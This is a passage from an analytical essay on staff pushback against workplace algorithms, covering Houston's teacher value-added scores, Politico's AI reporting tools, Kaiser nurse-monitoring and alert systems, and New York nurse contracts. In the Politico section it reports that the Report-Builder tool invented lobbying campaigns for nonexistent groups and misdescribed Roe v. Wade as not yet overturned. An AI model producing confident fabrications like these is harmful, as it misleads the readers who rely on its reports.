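It is less clear who noticed the fault first. In their letter, quoted by Wamsley (2020), the chief residents said they understood that someone had identified the error on the Tuesday and that the hospital had decided not to revise the plan before releasing it. If a resident raised it that day, the case passes all four tests for a catch. If an administrator found it, the residents forced the hospital to correct a fault it already knew about, which is valuable but not strictly a catch. The case is best classified as a probable catch.

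### Value-added scores in Houston

The Stanford formula determined who got a vaccine, and people could see from the list of names if the result was wrong. Teachers in Houston, Texas, had a harder problem because they could not tell whether the scores that put their jobs at risk were right.

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District judged its teachers partly by *value-added* scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. The private company SAS produced the scores with a system called EVAAS. Pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% in the last year, and the district measured it with EVAAS whenever it could. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith explained the method in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

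EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The system then divided the resulting score by its standard error, which measures how far chance could have pushed the estimate:

Teacher Gain Index = value-added score ÷ standard error.

An index between −1 and 1 meant "no detectable difference" from average growth. An index between −1 and −2 meant the teacher was "below" average, and one under −2 meant "well below". Two matching bands covered teachers who did better than average.

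Suppose two teachers' pupils both fall 3 points short of average growth. One teacher has a standard error of 2 points, so her index is −1.5 and she is rated "below". Her colleague has taught more pupils and has a standard error of 1.25 points, so his index is −2.4 and he is rated "well below". If the standard errors are right and the errors follow a bell curve, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will land in the bottom band by chance in any given year.

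The district defined teachers with an index of −2 or lower as ineffective, and in 2012 it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of them, but only 20% to 25% left each year. Accounts conflict on how many lost their jobs because of the scores. Ravitch (2017), an education historian and a critic of the method, says the district terminated 221 teachers in one year. The evidence in Smith's opinion is more modest. The union identified 12 members whom the district had moved to dismiss over low scores, all of whom resigned, retired or moved to other posts before formal proceedings. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of others it had proposed to let go at least partly because of their pupils' progress.

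### Why the teachers could not check

SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from the teachers and the district. The district did not audit the scores it received and admitted that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. Jesse Rothstein, an economist who testified for the teachers, couldn't reproduce the scores either, even though he had much better access to the code than any teacher.

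Even a teacher who proved a mistake would have had trouble getting it fixed. The district told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. Smith compared the system to a house of cards. To be sure her own score was correct, a teacher would have needed the data behind every other teacher's score.

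Some of this became public only because the teachers sued. The district had refused the union's public-records requests for the algorithm, saying that SAS held it. It gave the same answer in court, but the lawsuit also required it to answer written questions, and in its answers it admitted that it never verified the scores. Few teachers could have forced that admission on their own.

### What the court decided

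Seven teachers and their union, the Houston Federation of Teachers, filed the suit in May 2014. The district asked the court to reject all their claims without a trial. In May 2017 Judge Smith rejected three of the claims but allowed one to continue.

The surviving claim concerned *procedural due process*, the constitutional rule that a government must give people a fair chance to contest its reasons before it takes away something the law protects. Here, that was a job under contract. Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They couldn't have their urine samples retested because somebody had destroyed them, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers were in a similar position. The district argued that the constitution did not entitle them to SAS's trade secrets. He agreed, but concluded that the district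 then had to give up the policy.

The teachers lost on their claim that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of having effective teachers. Governments pass this test very easily because it allows blunt tools that produce only marginal results. Smith cited a Tennessee court that had accepted value-added results at a 68% confidence level because a civil trial requires only 51% certainty. That reasoning is poor statistics, because a confidence level is not the probability that a particular teacher is ineffective, but it shows how low the legal standard is. Smith also rejected claims that the system was too vague and violated equal protection.

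So nobody proved that the scores were wrong. For the due-process claim, Smith defined accuracy narrowly, as whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data. He concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to check this, not that any score had been miscalculated. He treated whether a correctly calculated score measures good teaching as a separate question. On that question, Rothstein conceded that there was pretty good evidence that a teacher's score correlates with her effect on test results. This concession makes it hard to argue that the scores were meaningless, but it doesn't show that any particular rating was right, because scores can be informative on average and still be badly wrong about one teacher. The teachers also alleged that the scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain types of class, but no trial tested those allegations.

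The case ended with a settlement in October 2017. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores. It also agreed to set up a panel of staff and officials to advise on appraisals and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The practical effect is harder to judge because the district said it had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. But it was still considering whether to use value-added scores again, so the settlement ruled out a use of them that it might have returned to.

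The teachers' successful argument was a values objection, that people should be able to contest the evidence an employer uses to dismiss them, even if every score were correct. Their claim that the scores were inaccurate is unresolved. The victory also depended on their working for a government, because the due-process rule binds governments. Nurses at a private hospital could not use it to challenge a secret score.

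### AI reports at Politico

A private employer can take on similar duties by signing a contract. In 2024 journalists at Politico, an American political news organisation, ratified their first union contract. The company had to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it used in newsgathering had to meet its ethical standards and have human oversight. (Journalists have no patients or pupils, so they are practitioners only in a loose sense, but they do have professional duties about accuracy.)

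The union objected to two tools. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's website. The other, Report-Builder, used Politico's journalism to write reports on request for paying subscribers. The union wanted the company to follow the contract, which required notice, bargaining and a person checking the output.

Staff documented the errors by taping printouts to an office wall. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, describes a test in which someone asked Report-Builder what the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" were lobbying Congress about. Neither group exists, but the tool produced a plausible account of both campaigns. Subscribers may rarely ask trick questions like this one, so a more worrying error was a report that described the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*,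 the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling, as something that might happen. The court had overturned it in 2022, and Politico itself had broken the news in advance. Politico's product team corrected this and some other errors after the newsroom flagged them.

At a hearing in July 2025, Politico editors argued that experiments with AI should not have to meet the editorial standards in the contract (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). Politico told Tani that subscribers were thrilled with the early results, and it had labelled Report-Builder as a test version. An outside arbitrator ruled for the union that November. According to the union, he found that the company had given no proper notice, that nobody had edited either tool's output, and that both tools had made factual errors (NewsGuild, 2025, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration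 on AI protections*). Politico's leaders told staff that they respected the decision (statement printed in full in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). In 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries.

This case counts as a catch because staff pointed to specific errors, the product team corrected some of them, and an outsider later agreed that the output was faulty. The arbitrator found that the tools failed to meet the standard of edited journalism, but nobody published an error rate, so a subscriber can't tell whether one report in three contained a serious mistake or one in three hundred. The ruling therefore supports the demand for human checking better than it supports closing the product. Editing every report might have cost more than the product was worth, in which case closing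 it was reasonable.

### Monitoring Kaiser's advice nurses

Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider based in California, answer calls from patients who want advice or need to know how urgently to get care. In summer 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI tool that rated empathy and tone of voice on these calls, according to nurses interviewed for The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). Outsiders have never seen the tool's output. The nurses objected in a petition that called for patient privacy, more transparency and the right to use their professional judgment. They took the petition's slogan from that year's protests at Kaiser hospitals.

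Kaiser ended the test in November 2024, but managers told union representatives that it might return. The union's account implies that the petition worked. Kaiser would not discuss the tool, so it may equally have ended the test because the trial was complete or the ratings were not useful.

One nurse told The Markup that the AI "would grade us wrong all the time". She may be right, but she spoke anonymously and no graded calls are public. Kaiser could settle the question by having experienced nurses rate a random sample of recordings without seeing the AI's grades, then comparing their ratings with the AI's. The same sample could test whether the tool marks down nurses from some cultures, a worry raised by Debru Carthan, a Kaiser radiology worker on a union's AI committee.

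More broadly, the nurses object to being monitored at all. Seven current and former nurses said that managers criticise or question those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until police reached him, knowing that the call would raise her average for weeks. Kaiser says that it does not use average call time to assess performance and that people review the output of its tools. Both accounts could be partly true if individual managers bring up long calls even though no official measure includes them.

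There is no direct evidence that shorter calls have harmed patients. A public-records request in 2024 found no complaints to the state regulator about call times. That is only mildly reassuring, because a patient whose nurse left out some advice wouldn't know anything was missing. The nurses can't tell either, since their contact with the patient ends with the call. Comparing patients' outcomes after long and short calls would help, though researchers would have to account for sicker people tending to need longer calls.

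A more important allegation for oversight comes from Pa Vue, a nurse who has represented colleagues in performance meetings. She said she had seen nurses scored lower for going against software recommendations because of their professional opinion. If so, Kaiser is discouraging the overrides that might expose a faulty recommendation. A few of the affected score sheets would be enough to check her account.

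The nurses' values objection to having software judge their compassion is now part of a much larger dispute. The California Nurses Association represents 25,000 Kaiser nurses, about 1,000 of whom work in call centres. They held a one-day strike over AI in March 2026, and the union began negotiating a new contract that summer. *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* (Vinasco, 2026) reported that they picketed across the state on 1 September over short staffing and AI protections. The call-centre nurses gain bargaining power from the other 24,000, but a deal about staffing could easily leave out their complaint.

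In 2025, Kaiser reached an agreement on AI with another group of unions, the Alliance of Health Care Unions. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) describes the agreement as the first comprehensive effort by a major health care employer to involve workers in all phases of AI. That makes it hard to portray Kaiser as refusing to bargain over the technology. The nurses' existing contract entitles them to notice of new technology, but their union says that notice sometimes doesn't come, so it asks members to report any new tool they encounter.

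### The New York strike

The New York nurses' strike of January 2026 produced written terms on AI, but these were a small part of the settlement. Nurses at the Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospital systems approved new contracts on 11 February. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, lists eight gains in *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026). AI safeguards are fifth, after staffing, health benefits, protection from violence, and protections for immigrant and transgender patients and nurses. Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected their first deal and approved a second ten days later, ending a 41-day strike, according to Newsday.

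The most detailed account of the AI terms comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which accuses the union's leaders of betraying the strike. It quotes the NewYork-Presbyterian contract, which allows a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation to use her clinical judgment. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, management and the union will "meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid it. The site says this guarantees a discussion but doesn't protect any jobs, which seems a fair reading of the quoted text.

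The clause on clinical judgment could be more useful, but it may not cover a case like Adam Hart's in Nevada. He refused an order from a charge nurse, so a hospital could argue that he was disagreeing with a colleague, not an AI. An older contract, at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital on Long Island, lets nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it, according to Kane, the union's executive director. Nurses could then catch a bad protocol before it is used on patients.

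The strikers did not base these demands on a documented error. The nearest thing to one was testimony to the City Council in November 2025 about Sofiya, an AI agent that phones Mount Sinai patients before heart procedures to give instructions and answer questions. Denash Forbes, a nurse there and a director of the union, testified that nurses still had to check Sofiya's work, as Scientific American reported. The director of the heart unit said that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. That is about nine hours a week, so it matters whether the figure already subtracts the time nurses spend checking. Forbes's account doesn't include a mistake by Sofiya, and the need to check a tool's work doesn't mean the tool is faulty.

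The strike's AI demands are therefore best classified as values objections, because they concern who should make clinical decisions and whether software should replace nurses. Whether the hospitals' tools were inaccurate is unresolved.

Events at Montefiore soon tested the new protections. Prism (2026) reports that 12 nurses returned from the strike to find they had to use software from a company called Datavant. Their job was *utilization review*, establishing that a patient needs care and that insurance will cover it. They assumed the software was there to clear the strike backlog, but managers told them to keep using it afterwards. In early July, the hospital laid off all 12. Montefiore denies replacing them with Datavant, which it describes as a program that helps with paperwork.

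NYSNA warned in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* that the layoffs could hurt patients as well as nurses, because these nurses used their clinical experience to challenge insurers' refusals to pay. The claim serves the union's interests, but it could be checked. If the union is right, Montefiore's patients should now be losing more disputes with insurers than they did before July, allowing for any change in the insurers' own behaviour. Montefiore should have the records to test this, but until it publishes them, the claim about patients is unresolved. The objection to replacing nurses remains a values objection whatever the records show.

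### Leverage and merit

Organised staff got results at very different speeds. The times below run from the first organised step to the outcome.

| Case | Time to outcome | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford vaccine formula | About 1 week | Probable catch |
| Kaiser tone monitoring | A few months, cause unknown | Values objection; wrong grades unresolved |
| New York AI terms | About 5 months | Values objection; accuracy unresolved |
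| Politico AI tools | About 21 months | Catch |
| Houston value-added scores | About 3 years 5 months | Values objection; accuracy unresolved |

The severity of the fault doesn't explain the differences. Stanford could fix its mistake by reordering a list, and it was under press scrutiny. Politico's journalists had strong evidence and an enforceable contract, but Report-Builder stayed available to subscribers throughout the grievance, the hearing and months of talks about a remedy.

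No objection in the five cases has been proven mistaken. This is limited evidence that the objectors were right, because nobody has published a comparison that could show they were mistaken at Kaiser or in New York. A union has little reason to commission a study that might embarrass it, and an employer that has dropped a tool has little reason to prove that the tool worked.

Many practitioners can't use these methods. Only about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review. Whether a faulty tool meets organised resistance therefore depends partly on who works with it. Good tools can meet the same resistance, since nurses who can close a hospital's wards have as much power to remove an accurate alert as an inaccurate one.

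## What mistaken resistance costs

The argument that pushback mainly does harm depends on three claims: some of the tools that staff resist improve outcomes, resistance delays those tools or reduces their use, and this harms people the tools would have helped. Each claim needs its own evidence. Staff may protest a life-saving tool without interrupting its use, in which case patients lose nothing, or they may stop a tool that never helped anyone. The bail judges and hiring managers who overrode good recommendations often made worse decisions, but overriding individual recommendations did not delay the tools themselves.

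### Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor

Nurses have protested against at least one tool that has good evidence for it. Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California use the Advance Alert Monitor to find ward patients who are about to get worse. Every hour, its statistical model uses laboratory results, vital signs, past illnesses and other data to estimate the chance that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. A chance of 8% or more triggers an alert. Nurses working remotely then review the patient's chart and contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician.

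*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2020) compared patient deaths with and without the programme as Kaiser introduced it in stages. After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser switched it on at the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues used stored records to identify patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that didn't have the programme yet. They compared 28,462 of those hospital stays with 15,487 in which a patient reached the alert threshold after the programme had started. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 20.4% of patients died without the programme and 15.8% with it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, the trend over time and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval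 10% to 22%).

The study was not a randomised trial. Kaiser drew lots for the order of the first three hospitals and ordered the rest by practical convenience. More awkwardly, Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant difference in vital-sign checks, treatments or changes to care directives that could explain the fall in deaths. They accept that a broader change in hospital culture might be responsible.

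AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from a US government health agency, reports that Kaiser's programme also dedicated the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital to rapid response. An experienced nurse with no assigned patients might save lives without any algorithm, so the study is good evidence for the programme as a whole but weaker evidence for the model.

Kaiser Permanente says the programme saves about 500 lives a year, which is close to the study's estimate of 520 (range 209 to 831). The study also gives 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible stays and about 153,000 such stays a year, or roughly 460 deaths avoided, so "about 500" is fair as an estimate for a full year with every hospital taking part. But Kaiser has also said publicly that the system prevented an average of 520 deaths a year during the study. That can't be right, because most of the hospitals didn't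 have the programme for most of that time. Applying the study's 3.8 percentage point difference in death rates to the 15,487 stays with a working alert gives about 590 deaths avoided over the whole three and a half years.

### Many false alerts, fewer deaths

On 22 April 2024, about 200 nurses protested outside Kaiser's San Francisco hospital. According to KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024), Michelle Gutierrez Vo of the California Nurses Association said nurses had found that the Advance Alert Monitor gave inaccurate alarms and missed some patients who were quickly getting worse. National Nurses United likewise complained in its magazine that false alarms from such systems take up nurses' time.

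Kaiser's own figures support both complaints. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) reports that clinicians in the pilot had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who deteriorated, which means 9 to 11 false alerts for every true one. The tool caught 25% of deteriorations in the pilot and 49% in the version that Escobar and colleagues studied, so it missed at least half each time.

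A tool with these error rates can still prevent many deaths. Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert. On the pilot's figures, between 80 and 100 of them will deteriorate within 12 hours, and staff will check the other 900 or so and find no emergency. By the study's estimate, 38 fewer of the 1,000 will die in the next month, or about one death avoided for every 26 patients flagged. By the break-even rule, ignoring the alerts would make sense only if saving a life were worth less than about 25 unnecessary checks.

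A nurse can count the 900 but not the 38, because a patient the alert saved looks just like one who would have recovered anyway.

Many of the false alerts are also less wrong than they seem. The model predicts only the next 12 hours, and a flagged patient who gets through them may still be very ill. At hospitals without the programme, one in five flagged patients died within 30 days. Among patients who never reached the threshold, about 4% died within 30 days of admission.

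Kaiser designed the programme to limit the burden. Ward staff don't see the raw alerts, and Kaiser says its nurses handle more than 16,000 a year, about two per hospital per day. Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser intensive care nurse, guessed that half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. If he meant this programme, that rate is far lower than the pilot's, perhaps because remote nurses screen the alerts. Time spent on a false alert could still harm other patients on the ward, so Escobar and colleagues looked at patients who had not triggered an alert and found that their death rate did not rise.

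The nurses' complaints were true, but they did not reveal new errors, because Kaiser's researchers had published both kinds by 2020. The complaints would be mistaken as an argument against using the programme at all, since patients did better with it than with the usual care it replaced. It isn't clear that the nurses meant to go that far, because their demands were compatible with keeping a tool that works. They asked hospitals to pause the introduction of *new* AI, and National Nurses United's *California Nurses Association demand patient safeguards against artificial intelligence technology* (2024) called for workers to have the power to decide "whether and how AI is deployed".

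### What the protest changed

The protest does not appear to have reduced the programme's use. Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* (2025), published ten months later, says the programme was in place at all 21 hospitals and praises the intensive care nurses at one of them for following its procedures. In March 2026, Kaiser Permanente (2026) still reported that the programme covered 21 hospitals and saved about 500 lives a year. These are the company's own accounts, and it could have changed the threshold or the staffing without announcing it. But the union doesn't seem to have claimed a victory over the programme. The Markup credits the union with stopping a different project, a pilot that would have used cameras to replace the staff who sit with confused patients.

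If the protest had shut the programme down, the study's estimate implies about 43 extra deaths (range 17 to 69) for each month of closure. Nothing suggests that it did. Because there was no delay, the argument from delay fails in the case that seems to suit it best.

### Sepsis alerts that nurses screened

A tool can also let staff disagree with it. At two emergency departments run by UC San Diego, a model called COMPOSER sends sepsis alerts to nurses, who decide whether to call a physician. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied its first five months. Nurses said they would notify a physician immediately in response to about 55% of alerts. For the rest, some nurses recorded that treatment was already under way and others suspected no infection, so not all of these responses were rejections. About 6%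 of all alerts were closed without an answer. The burden was light, at fewer than two alerts per nurse per month.

During those months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A forecast based on earlier data estimated that 11.4% would have died without the tool, a difference of 22 deaths among 1,152 patients. However, the death rate before the tool was introduced was 10.3%, so more than half of the apparent gain depends on the forecast that the rate would rise. The fall was significant at only one of the two departments, and the study had no department without the tool for comparison over the same months. The study also can't establish that the nurses' screening helped, because it had no group in which alerts went straight to physicians.

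It does offer a rare estimate of how much a dismissed alert might delay treatment. Boussina and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old man with sepsis. His expected wait for antibiotics after arriving was 7.7 hours if the nurse said she would notify a physician, and 14.5 hours if she said she suspected no infection. The nurse in the second case was wrong, at least in hindsight, but she did not necessarily cause the extra 6.8 hours, because a man with no obvious sign of infection would probably have waited longer whoever received the alert.

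### Slow responses and worse outcomes

Research on TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins, has a similar weakness. Boussina and colleagues report that a five-site study by Adams and others found lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed. Supporters of such tools can read this as a measure of the harm caused by hesitation, reasoning that if prompt confirmation saves lives, every doctor who ignores an alert for a few hours puts a patient at risk.

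But a slow response and a bad outcome can have the same cause. On a busy night, doctors take longer to answer alerts and to do everything else. Some patients have vague symptoms that make sepsis harder to recognise and to treat.

Comparing death rates between patients who did and did not get a prompt response can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 patients with sepsis arrive on quiet shifts, where doctors respond promptly to 90% of alerts and 10% of patients die. Another 100 arrive on busy shifts, where doctors respond promptly to 40% of alerts and 20% of patients die. Suppose also that a prompt response has no effect on survival. Of the 130 patients who got one, 17 will die, or 13%. Of the 70 who did not, 13 will die, or 19%. Prompt responses appear to save lives, but the whole gap arises because 60 of those 70 patients came on busy shifts, where the death rate was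 higher for everyone.

Researchers can adjust for how ill patients were, but records capture a ward's workload or a doctor's uncertainty less well. The bias could also run the other way, since doctors hurry to the patients who look closest to death. A hospital could find out by randomly delivering some alerts by phone call instead of on a screen, then comparing the patients' outcomes.

A slow response can have causes other than resistance. A doctor who confirms an alert four hours late may distrust the software, or she may have been resuscitating another patient.

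### Other warning tools

The Advance Alert Monitor is better supported than most tools of its kind. In *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that could show the effects of introducing machine learning into nursing care, and found ten, including the San Diego study. Some reported fewer deaths or quicker review of patients' messages, but several of the controlled comparisons found no effect or were too imprecise to tell.

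One of the ten was a randomised trial of 142 intensive care patients. The death rate in hospital was 12.4 percentage points lower when a machine-learning system phoned the charge nurse about possible sepsis than with an older rule-based detector. If the groups were of equal size, that is a difference of about nine deaths, so different outcomes for a few patients could have changed the result. Another randomised trial, which Escobar and colleagues cite, tested alerts about deteriorating ward patients and found shorter stays but no change in deaths.

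A nurse's general opinion of AI, favourable or not, is a poor guide to which tools to resist, because some are worse than what nurses already have and others are better. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. An AI score called eCART did best, but NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand, beat the other two AI scores, including Epic's deterioration index. At its high-risk threshold, the Epic score gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight for NEWS and 11 for eCART. A nurse who rightly trusted NEWS over the Epic score would have been mistaken to reject eCART for the same reason.

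### Has resistance delayed useful tools?

To show that resistance delayed a useful tool, someone would need evidence that the tool works, the date the institution planned to introduce it, and a record showing that staff objections pushed that date back. Cost, software problems and disappointing results also delay tools, and managers may find it convenient to blame the union. No case here meets all three conditions.

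The clearest example of a delay comes from Kaiser Permanente. In *KP-CNA Bargaining Update #12*, an undated note from an earlier round of contract talks, the company said it would pause further introduction of its Clinical Alert Notification System for one month because nurses and managers had raised concerns. The delay was short, and the nurses' objections were only part of the reason for it. Kaiser didn't say in the note whether the system used AI or what it did for patients.

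The union's resistance to the camera pilot may also have been mistaken. If the cameras were as safe as a person at the bedside, the union delayed a useful saving, but The Markup gives no safety results from the pilot. The union's victory may also have been partial. In September 2026 a nurse at Kaiser's Walnut Creek hospital told The Almanac that cameras were replacing the staff who sit with patients at risk of falling.

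Quiet resistance could do more damage than protests, because staff can leave a tool switched on and ignore it. Escobar and colleagues cite an evaluation of an automated warning score that front-line nurses largely ignored and that changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions. The score might have helped if nurses had used it, but clinicians also complained of excessive alerts, so nurses may have ignored it because it was not much use. The evaluation can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for opposite remedies.

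Ordinary logistics delayed the Advance Alert Monitor for much longer than any protest did. Kaiser began the pilot in November 2013, and the last hospital got the programme in January 2019. Escobar and colleagues attribute the order of most of the rollout to the limited number of people available to set up the programme. Each hospital also needed a properly staffed rapid-response team, which had to go into the budget.

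Front-line objections in those years seem to have improved the programme. Before the pilot started, Kaiser's leaders required a general consensus among hospital doctors and nurses that the tool was worth testing. For two weeks, alerts went only to selected physician leaders so they could see which patients the model identified. Doctors found the first documentation form redundant and annoying, and the team revised it more than 30 times. Dummett and colleagues report that clinicians accepted the resulting workflow. These steps took time, but the programme could not have saved lives if doctors had ignored it.

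### Limits on pupils' AI use in New York and Los Angeles

Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that the two largest US school districts took a much broader step in September 2026, when they announced limits on pupils' use of generative AI, which writes text or makes images. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

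The districts set both limits. A district can make such a rule without its teachers' support, so the announcements alone are not evidence that teachers' resistance delayed anything. Their resistance caused a delay only if they pressed for the limits and the districts acted because of that pressure.

The research on learning doesn't clearly support either a ban or unrestricted use. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A ban on all generative AI stops pupils from having a chatbot write their essays, but also from using one to practise fractions. On this evidence, a short ban probably does little harm to the average pupil's learning, though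 pupils with no other source of help could lose more.

### When waiting is worth it

Delay can also prevent harm. Suppose a hospital is considering a new tool that will probably help but might hurt patients. It could start now, or wait *m* months and use the time to find out. Let *q* be the chance that the tool helps and *G* the number of lives it would then save each month. If it is harmful, let *H* be the number of lives it would cost each month and *L* the number of months it would run before somebody removed it. If the test gives the right answer, waiting is better when

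(1 − *q*) × *H* × *L* > *q* × *G* × *m*.

The left side is the expected harm the test prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit patients lose while they wait.

If a tool has a 70% chance of saving two lives a month and a 30% chance of causing one extra death a month, waiting three months to test it loses 0.7 × 2 × 3 = 4.2 lives on average. If a harmful tool would otherwise run unnoticed for two years, the test saves 0.3 × 1 × 24 = 7.2 lives on average, so the hospital should wait. But if good monitoring would expose the harm within six months, the test saves only 1.8, and the hospital should start now and monitor the tool closely.

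If nobody tests anything during the pause, the hospital avoids only three months of possible harm, or 0.9 lives, and learns nothing. Such a pause is therefore hard to justify unless the tool is more likely to hurt than help.

*L* is longest when the harm continues after the tool is removed. A hospital can switch off a bad alert in a day, but it can't quickly rehire experienced nurses it has laid off or restore skills that doctors have lost. An objection to a tool that replaces people is therefore a better reason for delay than an objection to an extra alert, even if the alert makes more mistakes.

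Kaiser's staggered rollout shows that waiting can be useful. The hospitals still without the programme served as a comparison group, and without them Escobar and colleagues would have had much weaker evidence that it reduced deaths. Kaiser could use that evidence for years afterwards. The nurses' demand for testing before use makes similar sense for the bedside cameras, because Kaiser could compare falls on wards with cameras and wards with sitters before replacing more staff.

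Delay makes much less sense for the Advance Alert Monitor. By April 2024 the programme had been running at all 21 hospitals for five years, and Kaiser had published its effect on deaths. The hospitals could also switch it off quickly if something went wrong. Pausing it to check whether it worked would have put about 43 lives a month at risk, when there was already reasonably good evidence that it did. The case for delay also fails when existing practice is the dangerous option, because patients are exposed to that harm until the review ends.

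Kaiser could still act on the nurses' complaints about false alarms without pausing the alerts. It could raise the alert threshold at a few hospitals at a time, in random order, and compare deaths and workload there with those at the other hospitals. If deaths stayed the same, nurses would get fewer false alarms without harm to patients. If deaths rose, Kaiser could show nurses why it needs the lower threshold.

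## A legal right to override

If Kaiser does score nurses lower for going against software recommendations, as Pa Vue alleged, some of them will follow recommendations they think are wrong. A *right to override* is a protected power to set aside the tool's output in a single case. The argument for putting one into law has four premises:

1. Practitioners sometimes know better than the tool.
2. Employers or liability rules deter them from making some justified overrides.
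3. Legal protection would remove the deterrent.
4. The gain from the extra good overrides would exceed the cost of the extra bad ones.

The first premise is fairly well supported, since call workers in Allegheny County partly corrected for false scores and about one bail judge in ten did better than the algorithm. But a new right to override will change very little if nobody is deterring good overrides, and it will leave patients worse off if it mostly encourages bad ones.

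### Pressure to follow the tool

The best evidence of deterrence comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that managed care for older patients after they left hospital. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023) reported that managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimate, down from 3%. Staff who strayed from the estimates risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage.

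For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. If managers averaged the figure over a caseload, one patient who stayed three extra days would use up the allowance for 15 patients. Staff could override estimates only occasionally if they were to meet the target. The target discouraged good and bad overrides equally because it measured only distance from the estimate, not whether the patient was ready to go home.

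An approval rule puts less pressure on staff. In Allegheny County, call workers still screened out 39% of the reports for which they needed a supervisor's approval. So requiring approval doesn't necessarily deter staff much if supervisors are willing to give it. The same rule at naviHealth would probably have worked differently, because a supervisor with a 1% target has a reason to refuse.

The evidence from hospitals is mainly nurses' own reports. National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 nurses in 2023, and the Wall Street Journal reported that 24% of them had been prompted by an algorithm to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of that group, 31% said they were not allowed to override the decision, and another 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So about 7% of all the nurses surveyed said they had received such a prompt and were not allowed to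 override it. The union was campaigning on the issue, and nobody checked whether the prompts were wrong. There is no public count of nurses whom hospitals have disciplined for an override. Deterrence in hospitals is therefore plausible but unmeasured, whereas at naviHealth it is well documented.

Liability puts a different kind of pressure on health workers. California Assembly member Liz Ortega wrote AB 2575, a bill to protect health workers who override AI. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, she describes a "double bind" in which workers get the blame if they follow a bad output and risk retaliation if they override it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment that supports part of this. It asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the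 standard dose, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice than towards one who rejected it. When the system had recommended an unusual dose, a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard dose got no similar benefit.

The result matters for cases like Adam Hart's, although it comes from people reading a short scenario online and not from a jury. The fluids he refused to give in Nevada were the standard treatment for sepsis, so his override was the kind that is hardest to defend if the patient dies.

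### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave a name to the other half of Ortega's double bind. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it.

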